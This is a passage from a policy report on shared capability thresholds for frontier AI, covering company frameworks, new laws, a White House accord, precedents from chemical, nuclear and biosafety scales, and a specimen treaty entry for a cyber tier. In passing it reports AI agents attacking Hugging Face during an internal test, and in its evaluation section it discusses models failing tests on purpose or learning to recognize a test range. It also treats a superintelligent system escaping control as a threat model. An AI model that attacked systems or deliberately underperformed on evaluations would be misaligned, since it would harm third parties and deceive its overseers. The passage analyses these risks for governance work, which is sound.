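Three of the members may want a stronger body than the Forum. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are planning one modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf and can fine or expel its members. An AI body with similar powers could hold a company to a threshold, which the Forum cannot do. But if only the three companies wrote its rules, other countries would have little reason to accept them.

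### What the laws require

The new laws determine which models they cover by the number of calculations used to train them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, gives the EU's threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations. California and New York set theirs at 10^26, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's rules but not under either state's.

For the models they cover, the laws require companies to have thresholds or to accept outside checks:

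- **The EU's Code of Practice** gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute summarizes one of its measures as a duty to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each serious risk, justify them, and allow a safety margin. Signatories must define risk tiers by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
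- **California's SB 53** requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also follow what they publish.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach closely.
- **Illinois's SB 315** adds audits.

None of these laws sets a capability threshold. Unlike the Seoul commitments, SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company still chooses what to promise. Larch, the invented company from the start of this report, could publish a threshold for helping amateurs, Merrow could publish one for attacks carried out without a human, and both would comply.

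The EU goes further by requiring measurable thresholds, but companies have found this requirement hard to meet. The Future of Life Institute judged that the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were mainly qualitative. It found no clear link between thresholds and particular tests in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. Meta attached unusually plain consequences to its levels ("do not release" at High and "stop development" at Critical), but it also defined its outcomes qualitatively.

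xAI was the only company with numerical limits. Its August 2025 framework required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Both limits are easy to measure, but they concern a model's behaviour rather than its abilities. A model that could design a new virus would pass the first limit if it refused often enough. The EU's Code calls for tiers that are measurable and based on ability, and xAI's example suggests that companies could easily meet the first condition without meeting the second.

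### How OpenAI turned the laws into tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, serves as both its framework under California's law and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. OpenAI's American company is responsible for following it in the United States, and its Irish subsidiary in the EU. OpenAI therefore uses one set of tiers in both places, even though the rules differ. This is a modest success for harmonization between governments, although it involves only one company.

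The framework has three numbered tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. For cyberattacks and weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the wording of OpenAI's High and Critical levels almost exactly. The law did not lead OpenAI to rethink those definitions, but it affected three other things.

The first is the list of hazards. The EU Code requires signatories to address four risks, including harmful manipulation, so OpenAI covers manipulation for regulators, though without tiers, even after dropping persuasion from its own framework. Automated AI research is a separate category in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI's regulatory document treats it as part of loss of control and omits the "mid-career research engineer assistant" and the fivefold speed-up. The companies differ most in how they define automated AI research,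 and the laws have done nothing to standardize those definitions.

The second is the amount of harm that counts. The table compares the figures.

| Source | Deaths | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, following California's law | More than 50 in one incident | More than $1 billion |
| "Catastrophic" in the UK's National Risk Register, as the Frontier Model Forum cites it | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds |
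| Frontier frameworks in general, according to the Forum | "many people" harmed | Tens of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

OpenAI uses the same capability thresholds in both documents, even though the limits on harm in the first and last rows are far apart. If it had derived the thresholds from the harm limits, the much lower limit should have produced stricter thresholds. The identical thresholds suggest that OpenAI chose the capabilities first and attached the harm figures afterwards.

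The third is the record of changes. OpenAI promises to reassess the document at least once a year and to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, which makes revisions easier to follow.

OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but their definitions contain no numbers. It decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model had reached a new tier, but it does not list those scores in the document, so an outsider cannot use the definition of Tier 2 to check a grade.

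OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September, and Tier 3, its highest cyber tier, has the same wording as Critical. If Astra has also reached Tier 3, OpenAI would need to define a fourth tier, because the EU Code requires at least one that the model has not reached. Every other signatory will face the same problem when a model reaches the top of its scale.

Anthropic's separate compliance framework for California has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, so the law has led Anthropic to create a cyber scale that its Responsible Scaling Policy lacks. Google DeepMind's main framework is already closer to the EU's list, but it has only one cyber level and no higher tier for models that go beyond it. The three companies now address much the same hazards for regulators, but a government still could not convert one company's grade into another's.

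### What the White House accord's auditors would check

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of protection at each company: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

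The accord is voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord includes no penalties, no supervising agency and no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. Auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company designs a monitoring system to review one conversation in a thousand, an auditor who confirms that it does so can issue a clean report, even if that is far too few to catch someone building a weapon.

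The same auditor could check OpenAI's information security against the international standard ISO 27001, for which OpenAI is already certified. No comparable standard exists for deciding whether a model has reached High, or whether the safeguards at High are good enough. A common capability scale would be most useful to the accord here, because auditors would have something other than the company's own plans to check against.

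Desai (2026), an auditor writing in *Schellman CEO*, calls this gap a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible audit market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, less thorough competitors. Both writers would benefit from stricter rules, and Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance. But the problem they describe is real, because if companies choose their auditors and no rules set what an audit must include, a company can hire whichever firm asks the fewest questions.

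The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* sees the same freedom as an advantage, because it avoids the problems of government licensing and lets the rules adapt as AI changes. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that broke a public promise. That is plausible for a company that hired no auditor, but it would be much harder to show that controls had not operated "as intended" if the company had never published its intentions in detail.

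The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the accord may produce a shared scale. The US government may be developing one too. In June, Executive Order 14409 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes that framework as secretive. Secret tests could help the US government compare American models, but other governments could not check the results.

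### Should companies set the limit at all?

The Seoul commitments, the laws and the accord all let each company decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) draw on the history of nuclear safety to argue that companies should not make that decision. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

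Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr distinguished between measuring a risk and deciding whether to accept it. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor might fail and how many people a failure would kill, but in a democracy, he argued, public institutions decide how much danger people should bear. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies have taken over that decision. They also accuse the industry of using an arms race with China to justify looser limits than older industries had to accept.

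The companies' policies partly support this argument. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses about competitors make their safeguards depend on what other companies do, which has nothing to do with how much danger the public will accept. Other parts of the argument fit this subject less well, because Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military uses of AI and treat "existential" risks as speculative. They also wrote before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Astra was rated Critical. Both events make at least the cyber risks harder to dismiss. But their view on who should set the limit does not depend on how large the risk is.

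The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, agrees with much of that answer. It writes in its risk taxonomy that deciding on acceptable trade-offs "requires inclusive public discourse" and appropriate governance. The practical disagreement is about what to do until that discourse and governance are in place.

There is a good case for starting from the companies' definitions. Companies have already applied them to real models, which has exposed ambiguities that a committee might have missed, and only the companies have full access to their models. Waiting is also risky, because governments have been promising shared thresholds since 2024 while companies released models that reached the top of their own scales. An industry expert can propose a useful number as long as someone else decides whether to adopt it. Starr, who had worked on commercial nuclear power, proposed an upper limit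 of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of routine risk that people already accept. The UK's nuclear limit for members of the public is the same, at one in 10,000 a year.

OpenAI kept the same wording for High and Critical when it wrote tiers for a much smaller harm. A legislature that began with those tiers might never ask whether they were strict enough, and they could become permanent.

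Governments could reduce that danger by using the companies' descriptions of abilities but setting the limits themselves. Companies are well placed to describe technical matters, such as whether a model can take over a network without help, but how likely a deadly attack must be before a government restricts the model is a political question. California has decided how large a harm counts as catastrophic but not how small the chance of that harm must be, so OpenAI still judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

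A legislature could add that number, for example by saying that no model should raise the yearly chance of an incident with more than 50 deaths by more than one in 10,000. The estimates are still far too uncertain for anyone to measure compliance precisely, but companies would have to explain why they placed a tier where they did. OpenAI wrote Tier 2 with thousands of deaths in mind, so it would have to show why that tier is also the right place to act when the law's threshold is 50.

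## How other fields agreed on international scales

Governments have agreed on shared scales for other dangers, and four are useful precedents for AI: the UN's system for labelling chemicals, the scale for nuclear accidents, the World Health Organization's biosafety levels, and the lists of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Chemical labels: merging rival systems

The closest precedent for merging the companies' schemes is the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS). Before the GHS, each country had its own rules for deciding which chemicals were dangerous. The same chemical could count as toxic in one country but not in another, according to *Background* by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. A manufacturer selling in both needed two sets of labels and safety documents.

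UNITAR, the UN's training institute, recounts that the UN's labour agency, the International Labour Organization (ILO), passed a resolution on the problem in 1989. In 1992 governments at the Rio Earth Summit asked for a common system "if feasible, by the year 2000".

The organizers first had to choose which existing systems to merge. According to UNITAR's *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), they relied mainly on four: the UN's recommendations for transporting dangerous goods, and the rules of the United States, Canada and the European Union. They consulted other systems where that seemed useful. This kept the job manageable, but it meant that the global chemical scale came mainly from the UN and three rich Western jurisdictions.

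They then divided the work. UN transport experts led on physical hazards such as fire and explosion, the OECD on health and the environment, and the ILO on labels. Representatives of industry and workers took part alongside governments, and the coordinating group decided by consensus. For each health hazard, the OECD's experts compared the existing systems and the scientific reasoning behind them, then proposed common criteria. They agreed easily where the old systems were similar and negotiated compromises elsewhere. While the talks were still under way, Concawe, which represented the European oil industry in them, reported that the OECD had settled its criteria for acute poisoning and cancer but not for harm to organs. The experts on physical hazards could keep many of the transport criteria, which were already in use around the world.

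The coordinating group adopted several principles for the merger, two of which matter for AI. The first was that harmonization must not reduce protection, so countries can add to the common system where it is weaker than their existing rules. This partly answers the worry that a common minimum would lead strict companies to lower their standards. The second was that every existing system would have to change. This probably helped the negotiators, because every government could expect that neither its own rules nor a rival's would be adopted unchanged.

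OECD members endorsed the first common health criteria in November 1998, according to the OECD's *Harmonised Integrated Classification System for Human Health and Environmental Hazards* (2001). A UN subcommittee adopted the complete system in December 2002, thirteen years after the ILO resolution and about two years after the Rio target.

### What the chemical scale fixes and what it leaves open

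The GHS sorts dangers into hazard classes, such as flammable liquids or substances that cause cancer. The 2021 edition had 29 classes, according to UNITAR's *Options for Legislation and Standard Setting to Implement the GHS* (2021). Most classes have severity categories, with Category 1 the most dangerous. Acute toxicity, meaning poisoning from a single or short exposure, has five categories. For swallowed poisons, the category depends on the dose that kills half the animals in a test.

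| Category | Lethal dose by mouth (milligrams per kilogram of body weight) |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 |
| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 |

A solvent with a lethal dose of 250 mg/kg is in Category 3 in every country that uses the category. Assessors don't have to decide what "significantly" means, as they do with most of the AI companies' thresholds. Some other hazards have no numerical cutoffs, and classifying them can take expert judgment.

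Chemical manufacturers grade their own products. They may use data from any test that follows internationally recognized scientific principles, so two manufacturers with different data could label the same chemical differently.

Countries can adopt the Globally Harmonized System for classifying chemicals (GHS) in parts, which UNITAR calls "building blocks". A country may leave out a whole hazard class. If it adopts a class, it should use the common criteria, include the most severe category, and not skip any category in between. For acute toxicity, for example, it could adopt Categories 1 to 3, but not Categories 1 and 3 without 2. Most countries have left out Category 5, so a chemical with a lethal dose of 3,000 mg/kg would carry a toxicity warning in only a few countries.

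A similar rule would suit AI, because the companies disagree about which hazards belong on the scale. A country could adopt tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks but not for automated research, and the tiers it adopted would still mean the same thing everywhere.

The GHS harmonizes definitions and labels for dangerous chemicals, but each government assesses the risk of a chemical's use and sets its own limits. In the terms of the Larch and Merrow example, the GHS has shared labels and definitions, partly shared measurement, and no shared consequences.

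### Why adoption took longer than the negotiations

The GHS is voluntary. Governments hoped to have it fully working by 2008, and some moved quickly. UNECE's *Work in the area of chemicals, including Globally Harmonised System (GHS)* (2010) lists a law in force in New Zealand in 2001, before the UN had formally adopted the system, and one in the EU in 2009. But UNITAR's 2024 guide cites a finding that the GHS was still not operational in more than 120 countries, mostly developing ones. Governments have since set a new target of 2030.

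The UN subcommittee revises the GHS every two years, and the eleventh edition came out in September 2025, according to CIRS Group's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* (2025). National laws lag well behind. The United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) reports that the United States moved its workplace rules from the third edition to the seventh in 2024, a year after the tenth appeared. Australia completed the same move in 2023, and Canada went from the fifth edition to the seventh, so the three countries' rules are now close to one another.

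Transport rules have kept up much better. The international codes for shipping dangerous goods by sea, air, road and rail that took effect in 2025 already included the relevant parts of the tenth edition. The air code is mandatory for 193 countries. Transport treaties already had bodies that update technical rules regularly, and these bodies added the GHS criteria along with other changes. For workplaces and consumer goods, each government has to amend its own laws, often several of them.

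Another treaty, the UN convention on industrial accidents, uses GHS categories to decide which sites count as hazardous and fall under its rules. A non-binding scale can thus trigger legal duties when a treaty refers to it. An AI scale could work the same way, with one group of experts maintaining the tiers and governments deciding separately what each tier requires.

However, the same UN report notes that few experts from developing countries help maintain the GHS. In 2023 and 2024, fourteen countries with seats on the UN's two expert subcommittees, including India, Mexico and Nigeria, did not participate at all.

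### Nuclear accidents: countries that grade themselves

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) took much less time. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency convened a group of experts in 1989. The scale was in use by 1990. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it came in the aftermath of the Chernobyl accident. At first it covered only nuclear power plants.

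INES has seven levels. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Events with no safety significance are rated level 0. Foro Nuclear's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, from the Spanish nuclear industry's association, describes each level as roughly ten times as serious as the one below.

Under the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), the country where an event happens rates it. If the facts are unclear, the country may issue a provisional rating and later a final one, and it explains any difference. More than 60 countries have an INES officer, and the officers meet every two years. They have gradually extended the scale to transport, storage and other uses of radioactive material. World Nuclear News' *Event scale revised for further clarity* reports that 25 of the 63 member countries contributed to the revision that led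 to the 2008 manual.

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 tested this arrangement. Japan's regulator first rated it 4, raised it to 5 within a week, and raised it to 7, the top of the scale, a month after the tsunami. According to Wikipedia's *International Nuclear Event Scale*, the last change came when the authorities began treating the accidents at three reactors as a single event and added up their releases of radioactive material. The rating rose largely because the authorities had changed how they counted the accident, but people who followed only the ratings could easily have thought that it had suddenly become a hundred times worse.

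AI developers face the same question of what to rate as a single unit. Two OpenAI models took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and a scale that graded each model separately might have rated both below the level they reached together.

Fukushima also showed a limit at the top of the scale. It released about a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl, but both accidents are rated level 7. If each level meant a tenfold difference, Chernobyl would be at level 8, which doesn't exist. OpenAI's Critical level has the same problem because it is also the highest on its scale.

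Self-grading may work tolerably well for INES because a rating creates no legal duties. Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* describes the scale as a communication tool that is not meant for comparing the safety of companies or countries. A government still has a motive to play down an accident, but a higher rating does not force it to close a reactor. An AI developer whose model reaches a tier may have to delay a release worth billions of dollars, which makes self-grading much harder to trust. Japan raised its own rating to the maximum, but that is only weak evidence that companies would do the same.

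Provisional ratings are worth copying from other fields. OpenAI's early warning about Astra worked much like one, but a formal rule would also set a deadline for the final rating and require an explanation of any change.

### Biosafety: a scale its authors gave up

The World Health Organization (WHO) first published its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* in 1983. The manual is not binding, but countries based their own rules on it. Earlier editions sorted germs into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels.

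The fourth edition came out in December 2020 and dropped both the risk groups and the laboratory levels, as UAB's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021) reports. The danger from a germ depends partly on what the staff do with it and how well trained they are. Testing a patient's sample for a virus, for example, is usually less risky than growing large quantities of the same virus. But because the numbers matched, people had assumed that a germ in risk group 3 always needed a level 3 laboratory.

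Anthropic took its first step away from ASLs for a similar reason. One number had described both a class of model and the safeguards it needed. Anthropic had based ASLs on biosafety levels in 2023, almost three years after the WHO abandoned those levels.

Laboratories that follow WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* start with a risk assessment. They gather information, evaluate the risks, choose control measures, and review the result. All of them meet core requirements, and those doing riskier work add what the manual calls heightened control measures. The manual describes the aim as balancing safety measures with the actual risk "on a case-by-case basis". The biosafety association ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* adds that the approach is meant to keep equipment and working practices relevant to local conditions.

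Letting each laboratory choose its protections through its own risk assessment is probably safer when the staff are competent, but it makes laboratories harder to compare. Two laboratories could handle the same virus with different protections and both be following the manual. An inspector would have to judge the quality of each risk assessment, as outside reviewers now have to do with Anthropic's Risk Reports.

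The change was also slow. WHO (2021) writes that the new edition took five years and a consensus process with many stakeholders.

### Chemical weapons: lists tied to inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the only one of the four that is itself a treaty with inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The states that negotiated the convention sorted chemicals into three lists, called schedules, based on how dangerous each chemical is, whether anyone has used it as a weapon or could easily turn it into one, and how much legitimate industry needs it. A chemical's schedule and the amount at a site determine what a government must declare and what the OPCW may routinely inspect.

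| Schedule | Type of chemical | Government must declare a site above | OPCW may routinely inspect above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and close relatives with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin | 100 grams a year for research and medical laboratories; a country may hold at most one tonne in all | The same amount |
| 2 | Significant risk, but not made commercially in large quantities | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration amount |
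| 3 | Possible weapons or ingredients that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but it is on the least strict list because factories use it to make plastics. The negotiators considered a chemical's usefulness when they assigned it to a list, but none of the three AI companies considers a capability's usefulness when it defines a threshold.

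The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including any that the drafters did not think to list. Its schedules only determine which chemicals are routinely monitored.

That mattered in 2018, when attackers used a Novichok nerve agent to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. The Soviet Union had developed Novichoks during the Cold War, but they were not on any schedule. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding them to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018. Russia objected and made its own proposal.

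Under the convention's short procedure for technical changes to its annexes, a change recommended by the OPCW's Executive Council passes unless a member objects. CBW Events (2019) reports that in April 2019 Russia objected to the first proposal and Burundi objected to Russia's, so both went to the full conference of member states. Russia then revised its text. It dropped its opposition to the other states' proposal once they were willing to accept its own, according to Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

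The conference adopted both by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020. They added five families of chemicals, Chemistry World reports, and were the first additions since the convention itself took effect.

The lists changed for the first time in 22 years only after an attack, and even then the change took almost twenty months. But the episode also shows that 193 states can amend a technical annex without renegotiating a treaty, even when some of them blame another for the attack. The concession to Russia seems to have made consensus possible.

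### What carries over to AI models

All four scales rely on facts that are more stable than a model's abilities. The lethal dose of a chemical does not change over time or depend on who asks about it. A model's abilities depend on the tools and computing budget its users give it, and on how they phrase their requests. A developer can also retrain a model after testers have graded it, and if the weights are public, so can anyone else.

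An AI grade would therefore have to lapse when the model, its tools or its budget changed substantially. The GHS similarly gives many explosives a milder category while they are in packaging that limits the blast, and moves them to Category 1 if they are removed for any purpose other than use. A model that users can reach only through a filtered service could likewise have one grade in that form and a stricter one for its weights alone.

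Doubtful grades are also easier to check for chemicals than for AI models. A regulator who suspects that a manufacturer has understated a poison's strength can buy a bottle and repeat the test, which makes self-classification tolerable, whereas testers of a closed model need the developer's help. The GHS lets manufacturers choose their own tests because different methods should give roughly the same lethal dose. AI tests that differ only in their software can give very different scores, so an AI scale would have to specify the test as well as the cut-off.

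The Chemical Weapons Convention's production thresholds are hard to apply to AI. Inspectors can weigh a nerve agent, but a model's weights can be copied a thousand times in an afternoon. The closest equivalent to a quantity is the computing power used in training, which is only a rough guide to danger. AI also has no equivalent of Schedule 1, the Convention's list of chemicals with almost no peaceful use, because the ability that lets Astra break into a system also lets a security team find the flaw first.

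Another difference is that AI capabilities change quickly. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 34-fold between one edition of the GHS and the next.

A list of named models would go out of date even faster than the convention's schedules did, so an AI treaty would do better to define tiers by what a model can do, as the GHS defines categories by measured properties. The treaty could still borrow the convention's general ban. If states agreed that nobody may knowingly help someone build a biological weapon with any model, whatever its tier, grading a model too low would not create a legal loophole.

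## What a treaty would need from the scale, and who would have to agree

If a treaty defined tiers by what a model can do, its wording would have to be exact enough for two governments to run the same test and have the same obligations. The entry below gives possible wording for the lower cyber tier. It starts from the common floor that Anterola and colleagues propose and uses The Last Ones, a simulated attack on an undefended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

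### Illustration: a specimen entry for the lower cyber tier

This entry is an illustration. No government or organization has proposed it, and experts would have to revisit every number.

| Element | Specimen wording | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A model is in Cyber Tier 1 if, without human help, it can take full control of a small company network that nobody is actively defending. | Treaty text |
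| Test | The Last Ones, in the version that the treaty's technical body holds, with the same attack tools for every model and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. | Annex |
| Trials and pass mark | 50 runs. The model is in the tier if it takes over the whole network in 7 or more. | Annex |
| Computing budget | Up to 100 million tokens per run. | Annex |
| Who runs it | An institute in the developer's country and a second institute that the other parties choose. Each runs all 50 trials on the same version of the model. If the grades differ, the higher one applies. | Treaty text |
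| Duty | The developer's government forbids publication of the model's weights. It also forbids general release until its regulator accepts evidence that safeguards keep the public from using this ability. | Treaty text |
| Amendment | The technical body reviews the annex every six months. A change that brings more models into the tier takes effect after 90 days unless a third of the parties object. Any other change needs every party's consent. | Treaty text |

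A model must complete the task in at least seven of fifty runs for the whole 95% confidence interval for its success rate to lie above 5%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's running costs, fifty runs that each used the full budget would cost about $11,500, so a small country's institute could afford to repeat the test.

### The choices behind the wording

**Treaty text or annex.** Legislatures may refuse to ratify a duty if someone else can later change the threshold that triggers it, which is a reason to fix everything in the treaty text. But governments cannot renegotiate a treaty as fast as models improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes its limits into the definitions but lets a technical body change them. In an emergency, the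 head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

The specimen keeps the ability and the duty in the text and puts the test in the annex, so whoever controls the annex can weaken the treaty without changing its text. If the pass mark rose from 7 to 20, a model that succeeds 30% of the time would go from almost certain to reach the tier to about an 8% chance of reaching it, although the definition had not changed. The specimen therefore makes loosening the rules harder than tightening them. But if a threshold turned out to be unnecessary, as Anthropic decided about its 2023 threshold for autonomous replication, a single government could keep it in force for everyone.

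A government that loses a vote on a stricter test also needs a lawful way to leave the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects violations to become more likely if an agreement leaves states too little sovereignty. He recommends that states be able to withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so a party could leave before a country outside the agreement caught up. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

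A treaty would have to settle who grades the models. Companies know their own models best and can test them earliest, but a Tier 1 grade would block a release, so they have a strong reason to understate a model's capabilities. A national institute is independent of the company, though not of a government that wants its companies to lead. An international body would be the most neutral, but states would have to let foreigners examine commercial secrets and a model that can attack networks.

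Drafters have given different answers about who should do the checking. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve medium-sized training runs in person, so neither government would depend on the other's word. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which Chinese and Western scientists issued after a 2024 meeting in Venice, leaves the checking to domestic authorities and proposes an international body that could set standards for it over time. The specimen is closer to the Venice model but adds a second institute. Because the higher of the two institutes' grades applies, a model that succeeds 20% of the time would reach the tier in 99% of cases, up from 90% with one institute. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would reach it in 2% of cases, up from 1%.

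The second institute would probably have to work remotely on the developer's own computers, because sending an unprotected model abroad would create the risk of theft that safeguards are meant to reduce.

A common scale has to grade a model either alone or with its safeguards. The specimen grades the model alone, because a company can change its filters overnight and a thief who steals the weights gets the model without them. The form of release affects only the duty. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already grade this way. The drawback is that the public uses a model through filters and access rules, so a grade that ignores them can make a well-protected product look dangerous.

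**Publishing the test or keeping it secret.** If the test is public, any government can run it and check the result. Developers training on the test matters less here than with ordinary benchmarks, because a model that has practised on the range will score higher and land in the stricter tier, which no developer wants. The main danger is that a developer could train a model to recognize the range and fail. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the rules and retired versions of the range, and to keep the current version with the two institutes.

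### Where the entry fails

Outsiders could check the result only in part. Two institutes would count completed attacks, which takes little judgment, but neither could easily confirm that the model it tested was the one on sale. A developer that wanted a low grade could give them access to a weaker copy. Both institutes would also underrate a model that failed on purpose.

Two assessors would usually agree, except near the pass mark.

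| True success rate | Chance that one institute puts the model in the tier | Chance that two institutes disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 23% | 35% |
| 15% | 64% | 46% |
| 20% | 90% | 19% |
| 30% | Almost 100% | Under 1% |

These figures assume that both institutes run the range identically, and as of July 2026 nobody outside AISI had reproduced its results.

The entry becomes much less informative as models improve. Two of the leading models have already solved AISI's harder Zero Energy range, and all of them would almost certainly be in Tier 1, so the grade would not distinguish GPT-5.5 from GPT-6.2 Astra. It would still show when slower developers' models reached that tier. A second cyber tier would need a test harder than Zero Energy.

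The amendment rule is faster than the precedents but still slow for AI. With six months between reviews and a 90-day delay, a change could take about nine months. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow almost fourfold in that time.

The entry requires a company to get its regulator's approval before releasing a Tier 1 model, and an outsider would notice if it didn't. But the entry doesn't specify what evidence the regulator should accept. One regulator might accept a hundred hours of attempts by the company's own staff to get past the filters, while another might demand a thousand hours by outsiders. The same tier would then give the public different protection in the two countries.

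Anthropic anticipates this problem in version 3.4 of its policy. It asks countries that regulate separately to harmonize their governance, "including standards of evidence", so that they do not compete by lowering those standards. In the meantime, Anthropic suggests that standards organizations and auditors could review developers' safety arguments under voluntary arrangements. It gives no example of a shared standard. One candidate for the specimen is Anterola and colleagues' target of preventing about 98.5% of the harm that unrestricted access would add, but nobody has shown how to measure that reliably.

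The duty also has a serious gap because it applies only at release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July during an internal company test, so even perfect enforcement of the specimen would not have prevented the attack. Governments also could not recall a model whose weights were public before it was graded.

Other states would probably not accept the entry today. A British institute designed the range, and most of the published results concern American models. Chinese developers would have to give a foreign institute access to their unprotected models. China could instead contribute its own range, and evaluators could test every model on both, but that would roughly double the work and raise the question of which result counts.

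A treaty duty that depends on a model's capability level would also bind the leading country first. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so American companies would face the restrictions months before their Chinese rivals. A government may accept that if it mainly fears the technology, but is much less likely to if it mainly fears losing its lead.

### Why most treaty drafts count computing power

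Most published treaty drafts do not use capability tiers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most regulate models by the number of calculations used to train them. The proposals reviewed include drafts by the campaign group PauseAI and by the researchers Miotti and Wasil, Bilge, Trager and Cass-Beggs.

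| Proposal | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 operations | Regulation, with the threshold reviewed every year |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Approval and monitoring above the first, a ban above the second |
| Bilge | 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^25 operations | Development only in a joint international laboratory above the first, a ban above the second |
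| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 operations | Regulation |
| PauseAI | 10^25 operations, number of parameters, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's | Regulation |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | "Tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk | Development only in a joint international laboratory above the first, a ban above the second until safety is adequate |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A computing threshold | Audits by national institutes, which can pause development |

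The highest of these computing thresholds is 25,000 times the lowest, so counting calculations does not by itself produce agreement about where the danger starts. Counting them does make a threshold easy to state, and training at scale needs specialized chips that a few companies make.

Scher and colleagues write that they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system". They chose computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. This choice fits the harm they fear most, a superintelligent system that escapes control, because a test after training would come too late if a model could be dangerous as soon as it existed. A test between training and release can still be in time for the danger in the specimen, which is criminals using a model to break into networks. The right trigger therefore depends on the hazard,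 and a treaty that covered both loss of control and misuse might need both a computing power trigger and a capability trigger.

Computing thresholds also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. To slow this down, they also want to ban some AI research, though they call such a ban controversial and normally a bad idea.

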